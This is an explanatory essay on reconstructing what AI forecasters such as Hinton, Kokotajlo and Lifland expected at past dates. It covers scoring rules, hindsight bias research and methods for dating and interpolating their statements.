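# Backcasting AI forecasts: rebuilding past positions without hindsight

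## What is a backcast of an AI forecast, and when is one needed?

A backcast of an AI forecast is a reconstruction of what someone expected of artificial intelligence at an earlier date, using only evidence that existed by that date. Suppose someone asks in 2026 what Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected in 2020, and suppose Hinton filed no forecast that year, either on a forecasting platform or in a signed survey answer with a year and a probability. In a interview that year, MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he said that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) was "going to be able to do everything," but that this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" and a massive increase in scale. He gave no year or probability.

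Hinton's statements from other years come closer to a number. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (New Yorker, 2015) reports that he told colleagues at a conference that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070." In an interview for the book *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) asked him when a machine might keep up a two-hour conversation as well as a human being. Hinton thought there was a reasonable probability of that happening in 10 to 100 years, and a very small probability of it happening before the end of the next decade. In the *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, he recalled that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away. Some weeks later he told the New York Times that he used to think it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away," in an article copied in the forum thread *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial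 Intelligence*.

A forecast is a statement, made before the outcome is known, about what will happen or how likely it is. It must be specific enough to check against later events. A person's track record is their past forecasts and how those forecasts turned out. The snapshot date is the past date whose positions a backcast claims to show, such as December 31, 2020. The backcaster may use evidence dated up to the evidence cutoff, which is normally the snapshot date.

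That rule excludes both 2023 recollections, even though they are the remarks in which Hinton puts a figure on what he used to think. The 2015 and 2018 statements are included as older evidence, but the backcaster has to make a case for whether he still held those views in 2020, after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had appeared. The backcaster also has to decide whether to date the 2020 interview to October 20, when Hinton spoke, or to November 3, when the magazine published an edited text. A snapshot of October 31 would include his remarks only if the backcaster uses the date he spoke.

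A backcast is unnecessary when a contemporaneous record exists, meaning a forecast that someone wrote down and stored when it was made. Expert panels and forecasting platforms keep such records, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* could compare its panel's latest answers with those from summer 2025. An older example is the 2016 survey of 352 AI scientists, which Alexander calls a "time capsule of expert opinion" in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

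Many of these records, though, give the view of a group and don't show what a particular person thought. Ford also asked each of his interviewees for a year by which there would be at least a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he equates with human-level AI. According to the online version of the chapter from his publisher, Packt, five people declined and most of the other 18 wanted to stay anonymous. Ray Kurzweil (2029) and Rodney Brooks (2200) let him print their names. Ford interviewed Hinton too, so if Hinton gave a year, it is probably in the printed list without his name.

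Backcasters therefore rely on looser material, which is plentiful. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts, a research project on the arrival of human-level AI, had counted around 1,300 public predictions as of 2018, "of varying levels of quality." They range from single remarks to large surveys.

### Recovery, inference and rerun

People use overlapping terms for three different tasks. One is recovery, which means finding a position that a person stated and matching it to the right date and question. In the New Yorker article, for example, the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a 10 percent chance that AI never arrives and a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2030, so a later reader only needs to copy his figures and wording. The wording matters because two forecasts by the same person may answer different questions. Hinton was talking about "A.I.", without defining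 it further, in 2015 and about a two-hour conversation in 2018, so his second answer shouldn't be read as a revision of his first.

Inference means assigning someone a numerical position that they never stated. In 2020, Hinton said that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was a thousand times smaller than the brain with its 100 trillion synapses, though the ratio is nearer 570. He gave no growth rate in the interview and no timetable for the conceptual breakthroughs, so anyone who attributes a date to him has to supply the assumption that determines it. The size gap would close in about 2029 if the largest models doubled in size every year, but by 2023 if they grew tenfold a year.

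Even placing experts by their own quotes can involve inference. *The AI Speedometer*, deslop.media's chart of current expert opinion, places about 80 experts on 58 questions. Every placement requires a dated public quote, and the cell stays empty where an expert has not spoken. deslop.media still labels all the placements as its own inference, because an editor chose them by interpreting the quotes and the experts did not answer the 58 questions themselves. A backcaster who works from old quotes is also interpreting them, and should tell readers that the resulting positions are inferred.

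In a rerun, the experimenter takes a current forecasting system, restricts it to information from before some past time T, and has it forecast events that have since happened. A rerun doesn't involve anyone's old opinion. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this method backtesting or retrodiction. Climate modelers call it hindcasting, and the builders of some recent AI benchmarks call it pastcasting. *Forecasting Future World Events* (2022) used a collection of news articles in date order, so that a language model saw only articles published before each forecast. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, froze a library of 15 million documents for 1,417 questions, and the successor benchmark that Epoch AI describes has 1,907 questions. *Introducing Pastcasting* presents a tool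 that lets people practice forecasting on resolved questions, with a search engine that filters out the answers.

A rerun produces a new forecast. If a 2026 system, limited to documents from 2020, gives an event a 30 percent chance of happening by 2025, that is evidence about the system, provided no later information has leaked in, but not evidence that anyone believed 30 percent in 2020. The same would be true if Hinton himself made the forecast today using the filtered search engine.

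Planners use the word backcasting for another method, which starts from a future they want and looks for a path to it. At a RAND workshop in June 2024, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues gave 12 participants two scenarios of a flourishing world in 2045 and asked them to describe how society had got there (*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, 2025). Recovery, inference and rerun instead start from a real past date and are judged by what was knowable then.

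### Median, mode and score

A forecast of when AI will reach some level is at bottom a spread of probability over years, and a single reported date may be any of several points on that spread. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives even odds that the event has happened. Ford's question, with its 50 percent, asks for the median. The mode is the most likely date, the peak of the spread. Take an invented forecaster:

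| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 40% |
| 2041–2050 | 20% | 60% |
| 2051–2060 | 15% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | – |

Her most likely decade is the 2030s. Her median is about 2045, because her probabilities add up to 40 percent by the end of 2040 and reach 50 percent halfway through the next decade. "Most likely the 2030s" and "even odds by 2045" both correctly describe the same view. A backcaster who found the first remark in an early interview and the second in a later one could easily report, mistakenly, that she had grown more cautious.

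Real answers are lopsided in much the same way. A table kept by AI Impacts lists, under 2019, a survey with 296 respondents by GovAI, an AI governance research center. The table gives 2039 as the year for a 10 percent chance of human-level AI, 2059 for 50 percent and 2119 for 90 percent. The median is 20 years after the 10 percent date and 60 years before the 90 percent date.

A probability by a given year, such as Sutton's 25 percent by 2030, is one entry in the right-hand column of the table above. It does not determine his median. He put 10 percent on never, so the remaining 65 percent lies somewhere after 2030, and his median might be 2032 or 2080. The backcaster can report the 25 percent as recovered, but a median based on these figures alone would be an inference.

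Grading is possible once outcomes are in. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise at other levels. Checking this takes a good many forecasts at each level, which few named experts have left behind. The Brier score grades the probabilities more directly. For N questions, with pᵢ the stated probability and oᵢ the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not):

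Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. A forecaster who gave 80 percent to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on it, while one who gave it 40 percent scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, nine times as much. If the event had not happened, the first would have scored 0.64 and the second 0.16. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability q, their expected score q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² is lowest when the stated p equals q.

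Calibration and the Brier score can rank forecasters differently. Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 30 percent every time. He is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but his forecasts don't show which events are more likely. A second forecaster says 60 percent for each of the 30 events that happen and 10 percent for each of the 70 that don't. She is badly calibrated, since everything she called 60 percent came true, but she has a better Brier score of 0.055 and her forecasts are far more useful. Paleka and colleagues warn that calibration can penalize useful forecasting in cases like this. They also think the Brier score puts too much weight on questions with a high base rate, meaning questions about kinds of event that usually happen.

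Applying these formulas to someone like Hinton raises two further problems. First, his "very small probability" has to be turned into a number. If the event happened in time, he would receive a penalty of 0.98 if the phrase were read as 1 percent, or 0.81 if it were read as 10 percent. Second, there are few remarks to score. Liptay and colleagues report that their benchmark can detect accuracy differences of 0.004 between forecasting agents, but it uses 1,417 questions. Four or five datable remarks by one scientist will not support a ranking nearly that fine.

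### Where a backcast goes wrong

Later knowledge can get into a backcast. Hinton's own recollections from 2023 are the most tempting source for what he thought in 2020, but the two he gave, a few weeks apart, differ by ten years on the near end of the range. Documents can also contain later material. One copy of the 2020 interview is dated November 3, 2020, but below the text it has teasers for stories about Anthropic and DeepSeek, companies that did not yet exist. The headline also seems to have changed. It begins with "AI pioneer" in that copy, while Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, which excerpted the piece, has "AI godfather." Neither change affects what Hinton said, but the body of a page could also be corrected without notice under the old date.

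Some gaps in the evidence are easy to see, such as Ford's five refusals and his unsigned guesses. Others are harder to notice. Hinton gives no year for human-level AI in the 2020 interview, but in the published text the interviewer never asks him for one. The lack of a year therefore doesn't show that he thought it was remote or that he had no view on when it would arrive.

Sometimes the method changes while the evidence stays the same. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses existing answers from AI researchers. It merges two questions that earlier analysts had reported separately, one about tasks and one about occupations, and combines individual forecasts using the median instead of those analysts' arithmetic mean. This can shift the summary even though no respondent revised an answer. When forecasters change their own model, however, the forecast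 itself has changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges "huge weaknesses" in the same forecasters' earlier method, which estimated the arrival of automated coding from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) now opens with a note dated May 7, 2025, saying that changes to the model have noticeably lengthened one forecaster's timelines. Anyone who wants his position as of May 1 needs the version of the page from before that note.

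## How does knowing the outcome distort the memory and grading of old forecasts?

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, or to remember having expected it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It can distort a track record when forecasters recall what they used to think, and when someone else grades their old statements.

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a paper from 1975, describes the founding experiments. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four ways it might have ended. One group learned nothing more. Four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one, which meant that three of those groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated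 how probable each ending had been in the light of the passage. These are the averages for the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group:

| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

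Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. In all 24, the students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than the students who hadn't. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4.

A higher estimate after the fact isn't always a mistake, because an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. The gap fell from 10.8 points to 9.2, but the reduction was not statistically significant. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending put the other students' estimates for it 8.7 points higher, on average, than those who had not. A backcaster faces much the same task, because they also know the outcome.

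The endings also changed which facts the students considered important. According to the Gurkha passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Hinton's 2020 interview can be read just as selectively. A reader who credits later progress to scale could easily take his remark about scale as his real view and his remark about conceptual breakthroughs as a hedge.

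### Remembering one's own forecast

In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; journal version 1975), Fischhoff and Beyth tested people's memory of their own probabilities. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the USSR in 1972, students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, reconstructing any they had forgotten, and to say which of the events they believed had happened. 116 students completed both stages.

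About three-quarters of the students mostly erred upward on events they believed had happened, remembering higher probabilities than they had given. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57 percent mostly erred downward. The upward error seems to have become more common with time, affecting 67 percent of students after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. Fischhoff and Beyth did not test intervals of several years, which backcasters usually face.

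Those percentages count people. To measure how far their memories moved, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the median recollections. For events that people believed had happened, the remembered probability was about 54 plus 0.37 times the original, in percentage points, so an original 40 percent was remembered as about 69 percent. For events they believed had not happened, the line was 7 plus 0.63 times the original, so 40 percent was remembered as about 32 percent.

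This kind of error can substantially improve a Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gave 40 percent to an event that then happened, but remembers saying 60 percent. Her score improves from (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 to (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, though her forecast was no better. If she remembers 69 percent, as the fitted line would suggest, her score improves to 0.10.

The effect on a longer record can be just as large. Suppose she gave 40 percent to each of ten events, and four of them happened. Her true Brier score is 0.24. If she remembers 69 percent for the four that happened and 32 percent for the six that did not, her score falls to 0.10. The remembered forecasts separate the events that happened from those that didn't, which her real forecasts did not do. The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe only if they do so before the outcome is known, because afterward a remembered forecast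 of 0 or 100 percent always scores best.

Hindsight bias may not require knowing the outcome of the exact question. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), reports that the original study found the bias even when people learned the true values of other objects in the same domain. If that carries over to forecasts, impressive chatbots could change how an expert remembers a forecast about human-level AI. General-purpose AI had not arrived when Hinton told CBS in 2023 that he remembered expecting it in 20 to 50 years. The earliest date he reportedly gave in 2015, however, was 55 years away. His recollection alone can't show whether he shortened his forecast after 2015 or misremembered it.

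### How large and how reliable is the effect?

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found effects of similar size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. They called this small, but estimated that in some conditions it might lead 7 to 27 percent of people to make a different decision. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, covered 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42), measured as the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 is about 0.35 on that scale, using the usual conversion for groups of equal size.

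Both meta-analyses found especially large effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real-world events and case histories, which resemble AI forecasts more closely.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) had 890 participants repeat the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, and found an effect size of 0.60. They also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 participants and found an effect size of 0.40, according to another FORRT entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

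The more recent failed replication is *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers set their plan before collecting data. They repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. Pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided around that figure and may contain a misprint. FORRT's other failed replication, by Pinto (2024), has a very similar title and almost the same wording, so the two entries may describe the same data.

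Hindsight bias is well supported on average, but its size varies a good deal between experiments that use nearly the same method. A backcaster has good reason to distrust an expert's memory of an old probability, but can't correct it by subtracting a standard ten points.

Experts may also be prone to hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also titled *Hindsight Bias*, note that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, while the 2004 one, which had more studies and a tighter definition of expertise, found no relation.

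### Memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components, which would alter an AI track record in different ways. Memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), which Fischhoff and Beyth measured, changes the remembered forecast, for example from 40 percent to 60 percent. Storing the original forecast eliminates this problem because nobody has to remember it.

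Inevitability ("It had to happen") is a belief about the world that changes how hard a question seems to have been, even though the recorded probability stays the same. A grader who believes large language models were bound to succeed will think that someone who gave them a 30 percent chance in 2019 was foolish and that someone who gave them 90 percent was merely sensible, even if the evidence available in 2019 better supported the lower figure. Roese and Vohs report that this belief grows stronger when people have a good causal story. A satisfying explanation can make even a surprising outcome seem inevitable, and recent AI history offers a simple one, in which developers built bigger models and the models got better.

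Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about one's own abilities. It leads forecasters to claim credit for things they never specifically predicted, and it leads graders to assume they would have seen the outcome coming. Motives also affect this belief. Roese and Vohs suggest, as one explanation for conflicting results, that people who feel in control of a situation that goes badly tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders say they just knew. If so, after an accident with an AI system, its developer might understate how foreseeable the accident was, and an outside critic might overstate it.

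Roese and Vohs say that the components overlap and that the evidence for separating them is still sparse. But the distinction is useful to a backcaster, because looking up a stored forecast does not reduce the grader's sense that the outcome was inevitable or foreseeable.

### How a grader fills in a vague prediction

A forecaster in 2022 might have written, "Machines will probably write most routine code within a few years." A grader in 2026 has to decide what counts as routine, whether "most" refers to lines of code or working programs, and whether four years is "a few." Graders can choose meanings that make the prediction true or false depending on whether they like the forecaster, and each choice may be reasonable on its own.

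The word "probably" leaves similar room for interpretation. Suppose it could fairly mean anything from 60 to 90 percent. If the event happened, a friendly grader can read it as 90 percent, for a Brier score of 0.01, and a hostile one can read it as 60 percent, for 0.16. If the event did not happen, the friendly grader can read it as 60 percent, for 0.36, and the hostile one as 90 percent, for 0.81. Even honest graders can differ this way if they know the outcome before they choose what the word means.

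Experiments on outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result, suggest that intending to ignore the result does little to prevent the bias. In a preregistered replication, Feldman, a psychologist at the University of Hong Kong, and his team found that the outcome shifted people's ratings of a decision by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the shift was still 0.64 (with a wide confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.08). The participants rated decisions rather than forecasts, so the figures don't transfer directly. But grading a forecaster's judgment is a similar task, and the outcome may influence even a grader who intends to disregard it.

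### "Almost happened" and "only the timing was off"

Hindsight bias makes people think they were right, but experts who know they were wrong have other ways to protect their views. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for forecasts on questions such as the future of the Soviet Union, which he posed in 1988, and interviewed them again once the answers were clear. Experts who had been 80 percent confident were right only about half the time. Those who were wrong said, among other things, that their timing was off, that the predicted event almost happened, or that they had bad luck, according to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*. The second of these, the close-call defense, was among the most popular.

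Tetlock compared the experts' changes of mind with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. An invented example shows what the rule demands. An expert is 70 percent sure that her theory of AI progress is right. She says that a certain breakthrough has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2025 if her theory is right, and a 20 percent chance if a rival theory is right. It doesn't arrive. Her confidence in her theory should now be

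(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

She should lower her confidence in her theory from 70 percent to 37 percent. If she replies that the breakthrough was merely late and stays at 70 percent, she is counting the possibility of delay twice, because the 20 percent chance of failure she allowed under her theory already included it.

Some of these defenses are legitimate, however. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 80 percent fail to happen one time in five, so a single miss is only weak evidence against her. Near misses can also be informative. Suppose a question asks whether an AI system will score at least 90 percent on a test by year's end, and the best system scores 89. Those who said yes were wrong, but they understood the situation better than someone who expected the best score to be 40. The fair response is to count the yes forecasts as misses and, if the forecasters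 also predicted the score, to grade those predictions separately.

Bad luck is a fair defense if the forecaster stated the conditions in advance. If someone predicted an event "by 2030, unless a war cuts off the supply of chips" and a war does cut it off, the forecast is void rather than wrong. If they just said "by 2030", the forecast is wrong when the event doesn't happen by then, whether the cause was a war or anything else.

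The timing defense needs the most care with AI forecasts, since so many of them are about dates. Missing by one year is better than missing by thirty, and a grader who records both as "wrong" loses that difference. The invented forecaster in the earlier table gave a 60 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2050 and 75 percent by the end of 2060. If the event comes in 2052, her Brier score is 0.36 at the 2050 deadline and 0.06 at the 2060 one. Grading her at both dates gives her credit for being roughly right about the timing and penalizes her for being early. A forecaster who says only that the event is still coming can't get the same credit, because without a final date he could make that defense forever.

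Graders can also check whether they apply the same reasoning to failed and successful forecasts. If they forgive a failed forecast because the event almost happened, they should also mark down a successful one when the event almost didn't happen.

### Which remedies work?

Simply telling people to disregard the outcome does little, as Fischhoff's second experiment showed.

Roese and Vohs recommend "considering the opposite", in which people explain how a different outcome could have come about. They describe it as consistently effective. In one of the studies they cite, Arkes and colleagues (1988) told physicians about a patient's symptoms and then revealed the correct diagnosis. Physicians who had to give a reason why each candidate diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though some bias remained. People who try to think of ten alternatives find it hard, and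 may conclude from the difficulty that the actual outcome was inevitable, so Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three.

Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis of 95 studies is less encouraging. The studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not show smaller effects than the rest. That comparison combines different techniques, so considering the opposite might work even if others fail. But Roese and Vohs don't give an average size for its benefit, and the meta-analysis gives reason to doubt that it is large. The method at least takes little effort. Before grading a forecast from 2020, a backcaster could write down two reasons why someone in 2020 might have expected AI progress to stall.

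A stronger remedy is to keep the outcome from the grader. One person gives the grader each old statement with its date, the grader turns it into a question and a probability, and someone else adds the outcomes afterwards. Fischhoff's students who read no ending were in effect blind graders. His groups differed only in which ending they had read, if any, so the 10.8-point gap is also an estimate of how much bias blinding would have removed from their judgments.

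Blind graders are hard to find for AI forecasts. Fischhoff picked unfamiliar events so that his students would not know the outcomes, but anyone qualified to interpret a 2020 remark about language models knows what happened next. Blinding is more practical for obscure questions, such as the best score on a minor benchmark in a particular year. For open questions, backcasters can get the same protection by settling their interpretations before anyone knows the answer.

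Hiding the author's name guards against favoritism toward a friend or a famous scientist, but it doesn't prevent hindsight bias if the grader can see the outcome. Graders can also easily recognize well-known remarks without the name. None of the experiments above tested this kind of blinding on forecasts, so the case for it rests on reasoning rather than a measured effect.

A backcaster can reduce hindsight bias by writing a rubric, a fixed set of grading rules, before looking at any outcome. For example, the rubric might define "probably" as 70 percent and "a few years" as up to five. Graders must then use 70 percent for a friend's forecast and a rival's alike, whether or not the event happened. The rules may still be wrong, since one speaker's "probably" is stronger than another's, but the errors no longer depend on who was right. A backcaster who already knows the outcomes can still unintentionally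 bias the rules and the choice of test questions. Having someone else write the rubric helps, as does publishing the results under more than one reading.

Finally, two people can grade the same statements independently and report how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two graders sort 50 statements into hits and misses. They agree on 30 hits and 10 misses, and on the remaining ten each grader counts five as hits that the other counts as misses. They agree 80 percent of the time. But each of them calls 70 percent of the statements hits, so if they had sorted at random in those proportions they would still have agreed 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

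κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.52, these graders disagree often enough that the statements or the rubric are probably too vague. High agreement would show that they apply the rules in the same way, but they could still share a hindsight bias. Two students who had both read of a British victory might well have agreed that it was 57 percent likely, while those who had read no ending put it at 34 percent. Agreement figures are therefore much more informative when the backcaster also reports whether the graders knew the outcomes.

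## How is a forecaster's earlier position rebuilt from dated statements?

A backcaster should fix the question before looking for quotes. Suppose the question is what Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thought about AGI in 2020. That year he gave a median of 2041 on the forecasting platform Metaculus, but that was for "weakly general AI", a weaker system than AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces his medians and those of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo back to 2018. In it, Lifland marks his AGI median for 2018–2020 as unknown and adds only that it was "probably later" than his date for the weaker system.

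The AI Futures Project is the group behind AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI agents fully automate coding and AI research by 2027. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as an AI that can match or beat the best human experts at practically any kind of mental work. The group calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. A written definition like this lets a backcaster sort quotes by whether they concern that milestone, an easier one or something else. A backcaster who starts from a good quote instead will be tempted to change the definition to fit it.

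The next step is to gather every statement that might bear on the question. Kokotajlo's history draws on Metaculus forecasts, posts on X and a February 2024 remark that he expected to need money within three years because "that's about when we get to 50% chance of AGI." Search terms should be neutral, since a search for "Kokotajlo 2027" will mostly return statements in which he says 2027. Duplicates also need care, because several posts can report a single change of mind. In February 2025, for example, he wrote in at least two differently worded posts that his median was now 2028.

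### Dating the statements

Each entry in the backcaster's log needs separate dates for when the forecaster said something, when it became public and when someone collected the copy. For example, Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* dates his story "What 2026 Looks Like" to August 6, 2021, but cites an archived copy from September 10, 2025. That copy shows only what the text was in September 2025, and the author could have edited the post at any time in those four years. The backcaster should look for the earliest archived copy and compare it with the current page.

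The AI Futures Project's history has changed since Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published it on January 27. A copy cached on February 26 opens with their complaint about recent news articles, while the version now on the blog opens with a note about their views as of April. Titles can also be misleading about dates. The "Q1 2026" update contains views from April, which is in the second quarter, and the AI Futures Project's list of posts dates the "Q2.5" update to August 16.

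The purpose of a snapshot determines whether a statement counts from the day it was made or the day it was published. In January 2024, Lifland gave a median of 2038 in a survey at one of the project's workshops. A snapshot of what Lifland thought can include that answer from the day he gave it, provided the original response still exists, while a snapshot of what outsiders could have known about his views can include it only from the day it became public.

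A recollection needs one more date, for the time it describes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the start of 2029 at about 15 percent, and recalls having put it at around 25 percent at the start of 2025. The 15 percent was his view when he wrote the post, but the 25 percent is his memory of a view from several months earlier, so a snapshot of January 2025 has to exclude it.

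### Turning words into numbers

Many forecasters name a year without a month. Lifland and Kokotajlo treat a bare year as its midpoint, so "2030" becomes 2030.5, because they have no record of which part of the year the forecaster meant. The rule is simple and consistent, but it can create apparent changes where there were none. In August 2025 Kokotajlo gave a median of about the end of 2029, which goes into the history as 2030.0. In November he said "around 2030", which becomes 2030.5. The history therefore shows a half-year shift, though he may not have changed his mind.

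The same rule can also hide the size of a real change. Kokotajlo's median year was 2027 in January 2025 and 2028 in February. The graph shows a move of exactly one year, but the true move could have been anything from a few days to almost two years. Showing the whole year as a range avoids both problems but makes the chart less tidy.

Probabilities for a fixed year are much harder to convert. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30 percent chance of parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised this to 40 percent. The history turns these into medians of 2070 and 2050, with a "maybe" each time, but doesn't state a rule for doing so. One possible rule assumes the same chance of arrival every year. If a forecaster gives probability p to arrival within t years, then

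Median wait = t × ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

Under this rule, a 30 percent chance over the 22 years from 2018 to 2040 gives a median of about 2061, and a 40 percent chance over the 20 years from 2020 to 2040 gives about 2047. Kokotajlo's median therefore fell by 14 years under this rule, compared with 20 years in the published history, which is based on the same two forecasts.

In July 2022 Lifland gave both a probability of about 20 percent by 2036 and a median of about 2050, so his forecast can be used to check the rule. Applying the rule to the first figure gives a median of 2066, which is 16 years too late. Lifland evidently expected the yearly chance to rise. A written rule makes a backcaster's treatment of forecasters consistent, but not necessarily accurate. For Kokotajlo in 2018, the safest entry is the 30 percent by 2040 that he gave, with any median shown as a wide, inferred range.

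A backcaster should also log relative dates as calendar years, counted from the date of the statement. "Twenty years away", said in 2020, becomes 2040. Carrying the phrase forward to 2022 would move the forecast to 2042 without any new evidence.

### How long a statement lasts

A backcaster needs a rule for when an old statement stops counting as the speaker's view. Each statement could expire after two years unless the speaker repeats it, as Kokotajlo did in January 2025 when he wrote, "I still have 2027 as my median year for AGI." Statements could instead expire when something important happens, such as the release of ChatGPT. A fixed period is cruder and seems less sensible, but it is easier to defend because choosing the important events requires hindsight. Some releases that looked important at the time turned out not to be.

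A forecaster should slowly move her median later even if she learns nothing new except that AGI hasn't arrived. The invented forecaster in the earlier table gave even odds of arrival by about the end of 2045 and a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030. If 2030 ends without arrival and she changes nothing else, that 10 percent has to be spread over the remaining possibilities. Her new median is the date by which she originally gave a 55 percent chance of arrival, around mid-2048. A backcaster who still reports 2045 is attributing to her a slightly shorter timeline than her original forecast implies.

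If a statement has expired or never existed, the position is missing. Kokotajlo's entry for 2013–2017 is "Unknown", although he remembers thinking that AGI within his lifetime was plausible. It would be wrong to fill such a gap with a distant date or with the view of a typical researcher at the time. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a historian who made a similar mistake, concluding without direct evidence that the dispute over Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ended in 1940. Later archival work showed that the debts remained a source of tension for decades.

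The log should also distinguish between kinds of missing evidence. A search may find nothing, or it may find an interview that names no year, such as Hinton's from 2020. A later reader might be able to use Hinton's remarks for another question.

### Between two statements

Suppose a forecaster says "2040" in March 2020 and "2032" in June 2023, and a backcaster wants her position in January 2022. One option is to carry the last statement forward, which gives 2040. The other is to draw a straight line between the two statements. January 2022 is 22 months into a gap of 39 months, so the line gives

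2040 − 8 × 22/39 ≈ 2035.5

Nobody could have calculated this in January 2022, because it depends on what she said in June 2023. If she had said "2050" that June instead, the line would put her January 2022 position at about 2045.6. That is a ten-year difference, even though her statements up to January 2022 would be the same.

This matters most when people use the backcast to judge foresight. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have changed her mind, but the straight line puts her more than halfway to her new view ten months earlier, so she seems to have anticipated it. She would seem as perceptive as a colleague who actually said "2035" in January 2022.

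Carrying forward also has a serious drawback, because it makes gradual changes look sudden. On a chart, her forecast stays at 2040 for more than three years and then falls by eight years in a day. Readers will look for a cause in the spring of 2023, even though she might have been changing her mind since 2021. The method is also biased when most forecasters are moving in the same direction. If most are coming to expect AGI sooner, carrying forward will make nearly all of them look slower to update than they were.

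The usual way to handle an old statement is to show its age and a range around it, for example "2040, said 22 months earlier, plausible range 2028–2052." The size of the range could come from how far other forecasters moved over similar periods. Lifland's median fell by 12 years between July 2022 and January 2024, so a range of 12 years on either side isn't excessive. Strictly, though, that shift came too late to use in a January 2022 snapshot, whose range should come from revisions people had made by then. If other forecasters were already shortening their timelines before the snapshot date, a backcaster could also move the central estimate earlier. This is legitimate, but readers need to know that the new estimate is an inference.

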